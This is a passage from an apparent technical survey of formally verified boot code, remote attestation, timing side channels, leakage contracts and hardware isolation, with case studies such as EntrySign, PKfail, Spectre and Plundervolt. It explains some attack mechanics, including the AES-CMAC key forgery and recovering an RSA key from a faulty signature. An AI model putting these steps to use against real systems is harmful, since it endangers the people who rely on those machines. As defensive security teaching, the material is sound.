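The hypervisor on the cloud server starts late in the boot sequence. Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) describe the usual order in *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*. The hardware first reads its configuration from registers and from fuses, which are bits that a manufacturer can set only once. Boot code then starts a set of microcontrollers that bring up the rest of the machine. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor cores, runs next, followed by a boot loader for the hypervisor, the hypervisor itself and the customers' operating systems.

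The first code a device runs is usually stored in read-only memory inside a chip. This code is the root of trust, which means that it starts the chain of checks and no earlier component can check it. Nobody can alter it after manufacture, which prevents attackers from replacing it but also prevents the vendor from fixing it.

The basic property to prove is memory safety. Boot code must never read or write outside its own memory and the device registers, whatever the fuses, the settings and the next stage contain. Otherwise, an attacker might use an overflow to skip every later check. The verifiers need to know which addresses belong to device registers. Boot code configures a device by writing to a fixed address such as 0x1000, but nothing in the C program declares that anything exists there, so an ordinary analysis tool reports an error. The verifiers also need the linker script, a separate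 file that determines where code and data go in memory.

The first stage then loads the second and checks its signature with a public key held on the device. To create the signature, the manufacturer computed a hash of the second stage, a short fingerprint that in practice differs for any two images, and signed the hash with the matching private key. The property to prove is that the device runs a second stage only if the manufacturer signed it.

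Boot code must also run the same copy of the image that it checked. If it checks the image in flash memory and then reads the flash again to run it, someone with access to the flash can swap the image between the two reads. Verifiers therefore have to know which memory other devices can write to during the check.

### Recording what has started

A valid signature does not show that an image is up to date. An attacker can install an older version that the manufacturer also signed and exploit a flaw that later versions fixed. Measured boot makes such a change visible because each stage records a hash of the next one, called its measurement, before starting it.

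Many computers keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Software can change its registers only by extending them. If a register holds P and a stage reports data d, the TPM replaces P by

**P′ = H(P ‖ H(d))**

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If stages A and B start in that order and the register begins at 0, it ends at H(H(0 ‖ H(A)) ‖ H(B)). A malicious B can add more values, but it cannot remove its own measurement unless it can find two inputs with the same hash. For each stage, the property to prove is that it records the next stage before starting it. The proof also relies on a fact about the hardware, that software cannot set the register to a value of its choice or return it to 0 while the machine is running.

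A chain that begins at reset keeps the whole BIOS in the trusted computing base. In *Formal Verification of a Modern Boot Loader*, Constable, Sutton and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the BIOS from that base with a loader called SABLE. AMD and Intel processors have an instruction that starts a fresh chain late in the boot process. AMD's version, skinit, leaves one core running, turns off interrupts, blocks devices from the loader's memory and has the TPM record the loader's hash in register 17. That register holds −1 after an ordinary reset. Only this kind of instruction can set it to 0 and extend it, so a value other than −1 is evidence that the instruction ran. SABLE then uses the TPM to decrypt a pass phrase that the user knows. The TPM decrypts it only if its registers hold the expected values.

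Constable and colleagues adopted seL4's refinement method for the loader, but had not finished the proof as of 2018. Their design also relies on the processor, including its microcode, to carry out skinit correctly.

### Deriving keys from measurements

A TPM is too expensive for many small devices. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard, achieves a similar result with a secret that the manufacturer puts into each chip. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE⋆*, describe the chain, in which each key depends on the code that has loaded so far:

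1. The first code, called the DICE engine, checks the signature on the next layer, L0. It then combines the device's secret with L0's hash: **CDI = HMAC(secret, H(L0))**. HMAC is a hash that takes a key, and CDI stands for compound device identifier.
2. The engine locks the secret until the next reset, erases its own copies and passes the CDI to L0.
3. L0 derives a key pair, the device's long-term identity, from the CDI. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key.
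4. L0 derives a second key pair, the alias key, from the CDI and the hash of the next layer, L1. It signs a certificate that contains the alias key and L1's hash.

If an attacker replaces L1, the device gets a different alias key and a certificate with a different hash. If an attacker replaces L0, the CDI changes, so the device can no longer produce the identity that the manufacturer certified. The malicious L0 cannot compute the old CDI because the engine has locked the secret.

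The engine has to compute the CDI correctly and leave the secret unreadable. To prove that the secret is unreadable, the verifiers need to know exactly which action locks it on this chip and that only a reset unlocks it. For L0, they have to show that private keys never enter the output and that two different certificates never produce the same bytes. If two certificates could produce the same bytes, an attacker might run a malicious L1 and obtain a certificate that appears to describe a good one.

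### Convincing a remote party

The last step is attestation, in which the device signs a statement about which code it is running. A remote party first sends a fresh random number so that the device cannot replay an old answer. The device signs this number together with the hashes of its code. The remote party then follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with a list of acceptable versions.

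A measurement describes a program as it was when it loaded, so the hash stays the same if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug. Hashing only the code leaves out its settings, so a device with its debugging port open could produce the same hash as one with the port closed. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* therefore recommends that the inputs to DICE represent all security-relevant properties of the program, including its configuration.

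In *PARseL*, De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues (2023) verified code that runs on seL4 and produces attestations. They proved that the code is memory-safe and functionally correct, and that its branches and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. To keep the trusted part small, they moved network communication into a separate, untrusted program. They assume that someone correctly enabled secure boot before deploying the device.

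The remote party's software is also part of the trusted computing base, because it determines which devices the remote party trusts. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing checking services need separate code for each hardware platform, and that this code parses data an attacker may have written. A bug in the code for one platform can compromise the checks for all of them. *TrustMee* runs each platform's code in a sandbox to contain the damage. However, a sandboxed checker that misreads its own platform's evidence still gives a wrong answer, and the design assumes that the hardware never signs a false statement.

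### How much boot code has a proof

Amazon's proof, first reported in 2018, covers the first stage of the boot code in its data centres. Cook and colleagues used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, which explores loops only up to a set number of iterations. This bound left no executions unchecked, because all 98 loops in the boot code have fixed or easily found limits. CBMC could therefore unroll each loop completely and confirm that no further iteration was possible. The check took ten minutes on one processor core.

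The theorem holds for every configuration, device setting and second-stage binary. The verifiers achieved this by letting each device return any value when the code reads from it. They treated the cryptographic routines the same way, so the theorem holds even if the signature check accepts everything. An entry in Britain's 2021 research assessment, *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, puts the number of servers at more than 300,000 and claims that the proof shows they "cannot be forced to boot in an attacker-modified state". The theorem doesn't support that claim, because memory-safe code can still load an attacker's binary.

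Tao and colleagues proved much more about DICE. They showed that their code computes the right keys and certificates, is memory-safe, and never branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. They wrote the code and its proofs in one language, then translated the code into C. About two thirds of the lines they wrote for L0 went into a library that writes certificates. The verified code ran no slower than a conventional implementation.

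The printed theorem about the engine doesn't cover everything the engine must do. It omits the check of L0's signature, although the standard's first step requires it. The theorem also uses a hash of the device's secret as the HMAC key, whereas the formula in the same paper uses the secret itself. The difference is probably harmless, since the hash of a strong secret is also hard to guess, but the proof checker could not have detected it.

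In *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, Gordon and Weinhold (2025), who had no experience of verification, asked whether ordinary systems programmers could add proofs to existing code. They chose one property of a DICE boot loader written in Rust, namely that each stage erases its secrets before it starts the next. The specification requires every address from the start of the stage's memory to the end of its data to be "cleared". Ordinary Rust code clears part of this range, a short assembly routine clears the rest, and the solver deduces that together they cover all of it.

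The proof leaves "cleared" undefined and assumes that the assembly and library functions behave as specified. It also assumes that no copy of a secret exists elsewhere. It therefore rules out a gap between the two cleared ranges, but not a faulty erasing routine.

Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, worked on the applications that run on a device after it has booted, such as a hardware wallet for cryptocurrency. They write an application as one function:

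**step: State × Event → State × list of Effects**

The function takes events, such as a button press or a message, and returns effects, such as a request to display a payment. It has no direct access to the hardware, so developers can reason about it as ordinary mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq. Unverified code collects the events and carries out the effects.

Their list of trusted parts is long: Rocq's checker, the tool that extracts a program from the proof, the compiler that turns the program into bytecode, the interpreter that runs the bytecode on the chip, the Rust compiler, the cryptographic routines and the device code at both ends. They state a theorem about the bytecode compiler but have not yet proved it. All their test programs gave the same results as versions written separately in Rust, which is good evidence but covers only the inputs tested.

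| Work | What the proof establishes | Code covered | Specification and proof | Trusted code includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | No memory errors in the first stage | 783 lines of C | Automatic, with a test harness | Cryptographic routines, models of memory copying |
| Tao and colleagues, engine | Correct CDI, limited changes to memory | 205 lines of generated C | 533 lines, including the program | 853 lines of code for one board |
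| Tao and colleagues, L0 | Correct keys and certificates | 5,051 lines of generated C | 24,241 lines, including the program | Compilers, a solver |
| Gordon and Weinhold | Erasure of each stage's secrets | 1,332 lines of Rust before the proof | 742 added lines | 53 lines of assembly, large libraries |
| Bergeron and Gorna, update logic | No return to an older version | 218 lines, including the specification | 71 lines of proof | Compiler, interpreter, device code |

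The sizes are not directly comparable because the properties differ so much. Gordon and Weinhold expect their low proof-to-code ratio to rise as they specify more properties.

### From the specification to the circuit

On a very small device, verifiers can avoid trusting many of these parts by proving the firmware and the processor correct together. A hardware security module, for example, holds secrets and performs a few operations with them, such as signing a message. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework that compares such a module's circuit, including its firmware, directly with a specification of its operations.

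An attacker is connected to either the real circuit or an emulator that has to produce the same signals, and can set the input wires and watch the output wires in every clock cycle. The emulator can call the operations in the specification but cannot see the secrets behind them. If the attacker can't tell the emulator from the real circuit, the circuit reveals nothing beyond what the specification allows. A separate condition requires the circuit to give correct answers.

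Suppose a module checks a four-digit PIN and the specification returns only "right" or "wrong". If the module's program compares the digits one by one and stops at the first mistake, a guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail than one with a wrong first digit. The emulator receives "wrong" in both cases, so no emulator can reproduce the difference in timing. The proof therefore fails, which reveals the leak.

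Athalye and colleagues verified three modules. One generates short-lived login codes and consists of 2,950 lines of circuit description and 360 lines of C and assembly. Its specification is ten lines long, not counting the definition of the code-generating algorithm. For this module, neither the compiler nor the processor has to be trusted without proof.

Knox could not handle public-key cryptography because the mathematical definition and the optimized code on a real processor differed too much for a solver to relate them. Parfait, a successor from 2024, adds intermediate levels between the two. Verifiers prove the same kind of refinement between neighbouring levels, using whichever method suits each pair, and the results combine into one theorem. They can also reuse CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. Researchers used Parfait to verify a certificate-signing module with 2,300 lines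 of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description against a specification of about 40 lines. Zhao (2024) extended the definition of refinement to modules with random number generators, whose outputs the specification alone does not determine.

These modules run one program and answer one request at a time. The circuit descriptions of the Intel core in the previous section were dozens of times longer than theirs, and a server's firmware has to start many such cores along with memory and devices. Knox and Parfait also verify nothing below the circuit description, so they do not cover physical attacks.

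### Registers, binaries and updates

The property being verified determines what verifiers need to know about a register. For memory safety, Amazon's verifiers could assume that every register might return any value, so they needed no documentation of the devices. That method cannot show that a secret is locked, because it allows for the possibility that writing to the lock register does nothing.

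The proof by Tao and colleagues assumes an interface function that disables access to the device's secret, which each manufacturer implements for its own chip. On the board they used for their evaluation, this function is empty because the chip has no separate lock. An unverified boot loader has to cut off access instead, by leaving a special secure mode. They prove that the secret is locked when the engine finishes, but on this board that conclusion depends on the unverified boot loader.

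Vendor firmware has the same problem on a larger scale. Cook and colleagues report that when Amazon's engineers examine new hardware, they routinely find that a supplier's BIOS has set a configuration register and accidentally left it unlocked. That firmware was not formally verified. A proof could rule out the fault if its specification listed every register that needs locking, which requires complete documentation from the chip's maker. Many outside analysts have only the binary. Even analysts with the source often have no single program to analyse, because the BIOS loads its modules while it runs.

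Correct boot code can also run on the wrong hardware. Secure boot on a machine with several processors does not normally check the processors, so someone in the supply chain could replace one. *PA-Boot* (2022) presents a protocol that detects such a replacement, with a proof of about 7,100 lines in Isabelle/HOL. A proof about a protocol cannot show that the manufacturer issued its certificates to the right processors.

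With DICE, correcting L0 changes the CDI and therefore the device's identity, so the manufacturer has to issue new certificates, which can mean recalling devices from customers. This is one reason to verify L0 thoroughly before shipping it. When code changes often, its proofs need to be easy to repeat. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that Amazon developers have written more than 800 memory-safety proofs, which their tools rerun for each proposed change.

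Bergeron and Gorna proved that an update program keeping two copies of the firmware never goes back to an older version and always has at least one valid copy. To compare versions, the program needs the current version number to be stored on the device. An attacker who can restore an old copy of the whole memory, including that number, returns the program to an earlier state in which it will correctly accept the old firmware. Preventing this requires a hardware counter that can only increase, and the proof does not cover that counter.

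### EntrySign and the choice of hash

AMD signs its microcode updates, and the processor checks the signature before it loads one. *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking*, published by Google researchers in March 2025, describes EntrySign, an attack that defeated this check on several generations of AMD's Zen processors. It let an attacker with full control of the main operating system or hypervisor load their own microcode. In one demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random number instruction always return 4.

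Each update contains the public key for checking its signature. To save space, the processor stores only a hash of AMD's real key and compares. AMD computed this hash with AES-CMAC, which is a message authentication code and is secure only while its key is secret. It encrypts a message block by block. Write E for encryption with the key, D for decryption and K for a constant that depends on the key. For a message of full blocks m₁ to mₙ, starting with c₀ = 0:

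- For each block before the last, cᵢ = E(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ).
- The result is T = E(cₙ₋₁ ⊕ mₙ ⊕ K).

Anyone who knows the key can choose all the blocks except the last and then solve for that one:

**mₙ = D(T) ⊕ cₙ₋₁ ⊕ K**

The new message gives the same result T as AMD's public key. The attacker repeats this until the message, read as a number, is one they can factor. Factoring a public key of this type yields the private key, which lets the attacker sign updates. Every processor must contain the CMAC key to run the check, so extracting it from one processor would have been enough. The researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a published standard.

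AMD's check was not formally verified, and whether a proof would have excluded the fault depends on the specification. Correct code would have satisfied the specification "accept an update when its key has the stored CMAC value and its signature is valid", and the attack would still have worked. To prove the specification "accept only updates that AMD signed", the verifiers would have had to assume that nobody can find a second key with the same hash. The proof checker would have accepted this assumption, although it is false for AES-CMAC with a known key. A cryptographer who saw it written down would probably have objected. Similarly, the DICE proof establishes that the code computes its hash function correctly but not that the function is hard to attack.

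The games company could not carry out this attack from inside its virtual machine on the cloud server, but the provider's staff could, which matters if the bank relies on a trusted execution environment. Google's researchers also warned that the flaw could undermine late-launch instructions such as the one SABLE uses. AMD issued updates that replaced the hash function.

### A test key in Secure Boot

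Secure Boot, the signature check in most PCs and servers, depends on a hierarchy of keys. The platform key, at the top, authorizes changes to the keys below it, which control the lists of software allowed or forbidden to start. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported in *PKfail* that hundreds of computer models from well-known manufacturers used a test key as their platform key. The key came from AMI, a supplier of BIOS code, which expected manufacturers to replace it. Its certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half had leaked through a public code repository. An attacker with administrator access to an affected machine could use the leaked key to authorize a malicious boot loader.

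These systems were not formally verified either, but in this case a proof of the code would not have helped under any reasonable specification. The program correctly checked signatures against the keys it had. The false assumption was that only the manufacturer held the private key, which depended on how people handled the key files. The Orange Book similarly warns that a correct trusted computing base still depends on administrators entering the right parameters.

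Manufacturers could have caught the mistake by comparing the key in each finished firmware image with a list of known test keys. Measured boot can also reveal it, because a TPM normally records the Secure Boot keys along with the code. A remote party that lists the test key as unacceptable can then reject any machine that uses it.

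## Finding the timing leaks that instruction-level proofs miss

Most proofs about kernels and processors leave out how long anything takes, so a server can leak secrets even when it runs a verified hypervisor on a processor that executes every instruction correctly. For example, a games company sharing the server with a bank may learn the bank's secrets by timing its own programs.

### The confinement problem

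In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it processes. He considered a customer running a program, called the service, that belongs to someone else. For example, a bank might rent a program that calculates credit scores. Access controls can keep the service away from the bank's other files, but it has to read the account data and may try to send that data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that a service that gives wrong answers leaves the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves none.

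Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others use parts of the system that nobody thinks of as communication:

- The owner receives a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount.
- Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and the owner's program finds out by trying to write to the file.
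- The service can alternate between heavy computing and waiting for the disk. The owner's program notices that it runs faster or slower itself.

Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information. The Orange Book later used the term for file locks and similar storage channels too. Noise does not close such a channel. Lampson observed that, with suitable coding, the data gets through reliably if the service has any effect on the system, however small.

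He thought the operating system should find every channel and make the service's use of it follow a pattern set by the customer. If the channel was the system load, this might mean slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because that could use a lot of computing resources, he suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how many bits per second a channel can carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

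### What a slow channel can carry

The Orange Book's guidance classifies covert channels by bandwidth. Channels above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many terminals at the time, count as high-bandwidth, and those below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. The guidance also recommends that the trusted computing base be able, where possible, to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds.

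Dividing the size of an asset by the rate shows what these limits protect.

| Asset | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A million account balances of 64 bits each | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 2 years | 7.4 days |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Limiting a leak to 1 bit per second protects the weights of a large AI model but not a cryptographic key. If the weights are encrypted and an attacker can copy the encrypted file by some other route, the attacker only needs to leak the key. The limit also has to hold on the actual machine. If the machine leaked a million bits per second instead, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leak.

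Lampson's service leaks on purpose, whereas a program with a timing side channel leaks by accident, because its timing depends on a secret. As Lau recounts, Kocher showed in 1996 that the timing of RSA operations can reveal the private key, and Brumley and Boneh used timing to recover a server's key over a network in 2005. The bandwidth guidance helps little here because the secret is often a key.

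### Leaks from a processor that obeys its manual

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor has recently used. A read might take one cycle if the data is in the cache and twenty if it is not. Suppose the bank's program reads one of two table entries depending on a secret bit. The entry it reads goes into the cache and may push out some of the games company's data, which then takes longer to read the next time. Every register and memory cell still holds the value the instruction set architecture (ISA) prescribes, but the delay depends on the secret bit.

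Cryptographers responded with constant-time programming. They write code in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret, so the cache ends up in the same state whatever the key is.

That discipline assumes that the processor runs only the instructions the program calls for, but processors also use speculative execution. When a branch depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, the processor guesses which way the branch will go and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, leaving registers and memory as though the extra instructions had never run, but it does not restore the cache. For example, a program may check that a position lies inside a table before reading from it, yet the processor may read a secret stored beyond the table before the check is complete. If the next guessed instruction uses that secret to form an address, the cache keeps a trace of it.

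Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, the first attacks of this kind, in 2018. Spectre exploits a processor's wrong guesses to make a victim's code access secrets that it would never access in a correct run. Meltdown lets an ordinary program use the contents of kernel memory in the short interval before the processor blocks the access. According to Lau, nearly every high-performance processor shipped since the mid-1990s was vulnerable to these kinds of attacks, which crossed the boundaries between programs, between cloud customers, and between a web page and its browser.

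The attacks did not contradict any of the theorems about seL4 or Intel's execution cluster. The Intel proofs cover the results of microinstructions, which were correct. seL4's integrity theorem covers changes to stored values, and the attacks made none. Its confidentiality theorem does not cover timing. But a customer who read that a kernel provably enforces confidentiality would have concluded that no other customer on the same machine could read their data, which was false on the affected processors.

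Lau calls the problem a conceptual flaw in the design, not simply a bug, because a processor can conform perfectly to the ISA while its timing depends on a secret.

### What Intel had verified about SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create trusted execution environments called enclaves, which are meant to protect a program even from the operating system. The SGX instructions update shared tables that record which enclave owns each page of memory, and several cores can run these instructions at once. In 2015 Intel engineers reported at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, using model checking to verify that the instructions are linearizable, meaning that overlapping instructions have the same effect as if they had run one after another in some order. For example, if two cores try to give the same page to different enclaves, only one can succeed.

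In 2018 the Foreshadow attack applied the mechanism behind Meltdown to SGX. It extracted the cryptographic keys that SGX's security depended on, including a key for signing attestations. With that key, an attacker can convince a remote party that an ordinary program is running in a genuine enclave.

The ownership tables stayed correct, so Foreshadow did not contradict the 2015 result. Intel had not promised protection against such attacks either, since it excluded side channels within the processor from SGX's threat model. But this exclusion undermined the purpose of the product. People use an enclave because they don't trust whoever runs the machine, and the operator is in the best position to measure timing on it.

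### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract adds to the ISA a statement of what timing may reveal. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, use this one for part of the RISC-V instruction set:

| Instruction | What timing may reveal | What must stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Nothing | Both numbers |
| Conditional branch | Whether the program takes the branch | The values it compares |
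| Load | The address | The value loaded |
| Store | The address | The value stored |
| Multiplication | Whether either number is zero | Everything else about the numbers |
| Write to certain interrupt registers | The value written | Nothing |

The instructions themselves also count as public.

To turn the table into a property, run the program one instruction at a time, as the manual describes, and write down everything in the middle column. Call this list the contract trace, C(s), where s is the initial state. Let O(s) be what the attacker observes of the real circuit, cycle by cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and all initial states s and t that differ only in secrets:

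**If C(s) = C(t), then O(s) = O(t).**

This is noninterference, with the contract trace as the only information allowed to leak. Multiplying 3 by 5 leaves the same trace entry as multiplying 7 by 9, so both must take the same time. Multiplying 0 by 5 leaves a different entry and may be faster. A multiplier that finished early whenever its operands were small would break the contract.

A processor vulnerable to Spectre also violates the contract. The read beyond the end of the table never happens in a run that follows the manual, so it adds nothing to C(s) or C(t). If the secret read there changes the timing, the observations differ even though the traces are equal. The contract rules out the attack without mentioning caches or speculation, and it would likewise rule out an undiscovered attack on some other part of the processor. A contract lists what may leak and forbids everything else,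 whereas Lampson wanted the system's designers to list every channel and block it.

The contract also divides the work between software and hardware. If programmers keep secrets out of C, and the processor satisfies the formula, then secrets stay out of O. Without an agreed contract, programmers have to guess what the processor reveals. The proof of HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, is sound but assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues point out that this is untrue on some Arm and older Intel-compatible platforms.

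### Checking a contract against a circuit

Taken literally, the formula compares four machines: two copies of the ISA model, which produce the contract traces, and two copies of the register-transfer-level (RTL) circuit, which produce the observations. Model-checking tools such as LeaVe and Contract Shadow Logic avoid the two ISA models by taking the contract trace from the circuit itself, at the stage where instructions finish. They then search for a case where the traces agree but the observations differ.

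This saving relies on the circuit executing instructions correctly. If a faulty circuit loads from the wrong address, it also records that address in the trace, and the comparison no longer checks the contract that programmers rely on. Someone therefore has to establish the circuit's correctness separately. Lau and colleagues add that these tools typically assume no interrupts or external inputs occur, and that growth in the number of states limits the size of circuit they can handle.

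Granite, a method published in July 2026 for the proof assistant Rocq, establishes correctness and the absence of leaks together. The verifiers prove that a function f exists such that, for every initial state s:

**O(s) = f(public data, C(s))**

If a processor's observations are a function f of the public data and the contract trace, two runs that agree on both produce the same observations, so the contract holds. The verifiers are free to choose f, and people who rely on the theorem don't have to read it. A processor may therefore take any number of cycles to execute an instruction, as long as that number does not depend on anything hidden.

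The verifiers construct f using a second copy of the processor, called the shadow core, which exists only in the proof. It runs the same program, but its data memory contains dummy values such as zeros. When the real processor decides a branch using secret data, the shadow core gets the decision from the contract trace. It gets load and store addresses the same way. For a multiplication, it gets only whether one of the numbers is zero, and multiplies zeros or ones accordingly. The verifiers then prove by induction over clock cycles that the two cores keep the same timing. Since the shadow core never receives a secret, the real core's timing can't depend on one.

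If a secret affected the real processor's timing during a wrong guess, the trace would have no entry that let the shadow core reproduce the effect, and the proof would fail. The proof would also fail if the processor handled an interrupt immediately when a secret bit was 1 but waited when it was 0. This second check matters because researchers have found interrupt-timing attacks on Sancus, a small research processor with its own security proof.

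### What the Granite proof covers

Lau and colleagues verified a processor that processes instructions in four stages, predicts branches, and handles exceptions, interrupts and device communication. They started with a simpler design and added the branch predictor in less than a day without changing the specification. Adding interrupts required changes to both the specification and the proof. They also verified a second processor, organised differently, against essentially the same specification.

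The paper gives no total size for the proof. Someone who wants to rely on it has to check a contract of about 700 lines, the definition of what the attacker observes, and the models of memory and the outside world. They also have to trust Rocq's proof checker and a 200-line program that translates the design into SystemVerilog, a standard language for circuits. They don't need to inspect the circuit or the function f.

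The verifiers removed the contract from this list by combining the processor proof with one about software. They wrote an analysis that checks whether a RISC-V program is constant-time, and proved that it never accepts a program that isn't. The analysis accepted an existing implementation of the cipher Salsa20 in less than a second. Together, the proofs establish that this implementation, running on this processor, reveals none of its data through timing. The combined theorem doesn't mention the contract, so a mistake in the contract could not make it false.

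The memory system is the largest gap. The proof assumes that its response time may depend on the addresses programs use but never on the stored values, and Lau and colleagues have not verified any caches against this assumption. The processor runs one thread and has no address translation, and its programs can't modify their own code. The attacker in the proof watches the wires that connect the processor to its devices, not the processor's caches from another program on the same machine. Granite therefore shows whether the bank's software would leak its secrets on a machine of its own, but not whether it would leak them on a machine shared with the games company.

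### Proving that neighbours cannot affect each other

*Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) addresses timing leaks with a property called strong isolation. Programs on one machine must behave, as far as anyone can observe, as if each had a separate machine, connected to the others only by a defined interface. The specification gives each program its own machine, so there is no shared cache or memory bus through which one program's activity could slow down another. When one program replaces another on a core, the specification discards the old machine and starts a new one, keeping only what it explicitly lists, such as the contents of registers.

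The real design has several cores that share a memory, and it approximates the separate machines in two ways. First, it divides every resource that programs use at the same time. Each core may send requests to memory only in its own fixed cycles, whether or not the other cores have anything to send. Second, the processor purges the resources that programs use one after another, emptying the pipeline, the caches and the branch predictor at every switch between programs.

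Purging is easy to get wrong. Clearing a cache line by line is slow, so a designer might attach a number to each line and treat the line as valid only if its number matches a central counter. Adding 1 to the counter then invalidates the whole cache in one cycle. But an eight-bit counter repeats after 256 switches, which makes lines from 256 switches ago valid again. Lau and colleagues note that tests or a bounded model checker might miss this fault, whereas their specification rules it out. Clearing the lines properly before the counter overflows restores isolation, but the extra delay reveals something about the number of switches, so the policy has to allow that leak.

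The version with caches consists of 2,850 lines of hardware description, a 280-line specification and 17,750 lines of proof. That is about six lines of proof per line of design, compared with 24 for the first seL4 proof. The ratio is lower partly because the verifiers only had to prove that neighbours do not affect the processor's results, not that those results are correct. They used Rocq for the overall argument and an automatic solver for the properties of single clock cycles. A user has to trust the solver and an unverified translation between two versions of the hardware language.

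Strong isolation doesn't stop a program from leaking through its own running time, which even a remote attacker could measure. The purge can also leak, because clearing a cache takes longer if the departing program has changed many lines, and the next program may be able to measure the delay. The hardware could always wait for the longest possible time, but Lau and colleagues think this may slow the machine unacceptably. Because the purge can leak, even constant-time software on a strongly isolated machine isn't guaranteed to keep its secrets. The fixed memory cycles also waste bandwidth, since a busy customer can't use what an idle neighbour leaves free, and cloud providers make money by sharing such resources.

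### Time protection in seL4

seL4's researchers approach the same problem from the operating system. Under time protection, the kernel does for timing what it already does for memory, using whatever means the hardware provides:

- It divides the shared cache. The physical address of a page determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the kernel gives the bank and the games company pages that map to different parts. Each also gets its own copy of the kernel's code.
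- It clears the state that cannot be divided, such as the branch predictor and each core's private caches, whenever the core passes from one customer to the other.
- It waits before starting the next customer, so that every switch takes equally long. If clearing takes between 2,000 and 10,000 cycles, the next customer always starts after 10,000. This is Lampson's idea of slowing a program down to a fixed pattern.

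The first measure requires the processor to have a known, fixed mapping between addresses and parts of the cache. The second requires an instruction that resets all hidden state on the core, including undocumented state. The third requires a reliable upper limit on how long that reset takes.

Ordinary processors do not meet all these needs. Dividing the cache also leaves the connections between cores and memory shared, so two customers running at the same time can still slow each other down. Wistoff and colleagues, including seL4's Gernot Heiser, built a RISC-V instruction that resets a core's state. According to Lau and colleagues, experiments showed that timing after the reset did not depend on what had run before, and that the overhead was low. This result was measured rather than proved, and the seL4 kernel's newest time protection mechanisms also lack a proof.

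### How far commercial processors are from a contract

No vendor appears to have published a complete leakage contract for a server processor, or a proof that a chip satisfies one. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, the current trusted execution environments for whole virtual machines, mitigate some timing attacks. Lau judges that they still leave timing channels open and expects more attacks, because their designers did not aim to exclude such channels in general.

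Vendors do make narrower promises about timing. Arm and Intel document modes in which the execution time of certain instructions doesn't depend on their data, and RISC-V has an optional extension with a similar list. Programmers can use such a list to check whether multiplication is safe to use on a secret. The list doesn't cover what the processor does after a wrong prediction, or what another program can learn from a shared cache. Outsiders can also propose a contract for a finished chip and run large numbers of generated programs to look for violations. This testing can find violations but can't prove that there are none.

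A proof for a server processor would have to cover far more than existing ones do. The Granite processor has one core and completes its instructions in order, whereas a server core keeps many instructions in progress, executes them out of order, and shares caches and memory with other cores. For now, the bank can get strong isolation from the games company by renting a whole machine, which is what the specification describes. It would still have to ensure that its own programs do not reveal secrets through how long they take to answer network requests.

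## Accounting for physical faults and physical access

Renting a whole machine keeps the games company away from the bank's data, but it does not protect the bank from faults in the machine's electronics or from people who can open its case. Proofs about kernels, processors and firmware assume that the electronics work correctly and that nobody tampers with them.

### The digital abstraction

A wire in a chip carries a voltage that can take any value within a range. Engineers count low voltages as 0 and high ones as 1, and design the circuit so that every signal settles before a register stores it. They can then reason as if the chip contained only 0s and 1s that change once per clock cycle, a simplification called the digital abstraction. In this abstraction, every gate computes its function and every memory cell keeps its bit until something writes to it.

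The abstraction holds only under certain operating conditions. A signal that leaves one register has to pass through a series of gates and reach the next register before the clock ticks again. If T is the time between ticks:

**T ≥ delay of the slowest path through the gates + time the registers need**

At 4 GHz, the clock period T is 250 picoseconds. Suppose the slowest path takes 200 picoseconds and the registers need 30, which leaves a margin of 20. Gates slow down when the voltage drops. If they become 15% slower, the path takes 230 picoseconds, the total rises to 260, and the register may store the wrong bit. Manufacturers therefore specify the voltages, temperatures and clock speeds at which a chip works, and seL4's proofs assume that the processor stays within those limits.

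### Faults that software can cause

Many processors let privileged software adjust the voltage to save power. In 2019, researchers showed that such software could lower an Intel processor's voltage until calculations inside an SGX enclave went wrong, an attack called Plundervolt. Intel responded with updates that lock the voltage control. The attack would not contradict a proof that the processor's multiplier is correct, because the chip was operating outside the conditions that the proof assumes.

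A single faulty RSA signature can reveal the private key. The public number N is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a signature s on a message m satisfies sᵉ = m modulo N, where e is public. To save time, many programs compute s modulo p and modulo q separately and then combine the results. If a fault corrupts only the result modulo p, the faulty signature s′ makes s′ᵉ − m a multiple of q but not of p, so the greatest common divisor of s′ᵉ − m and N is q.

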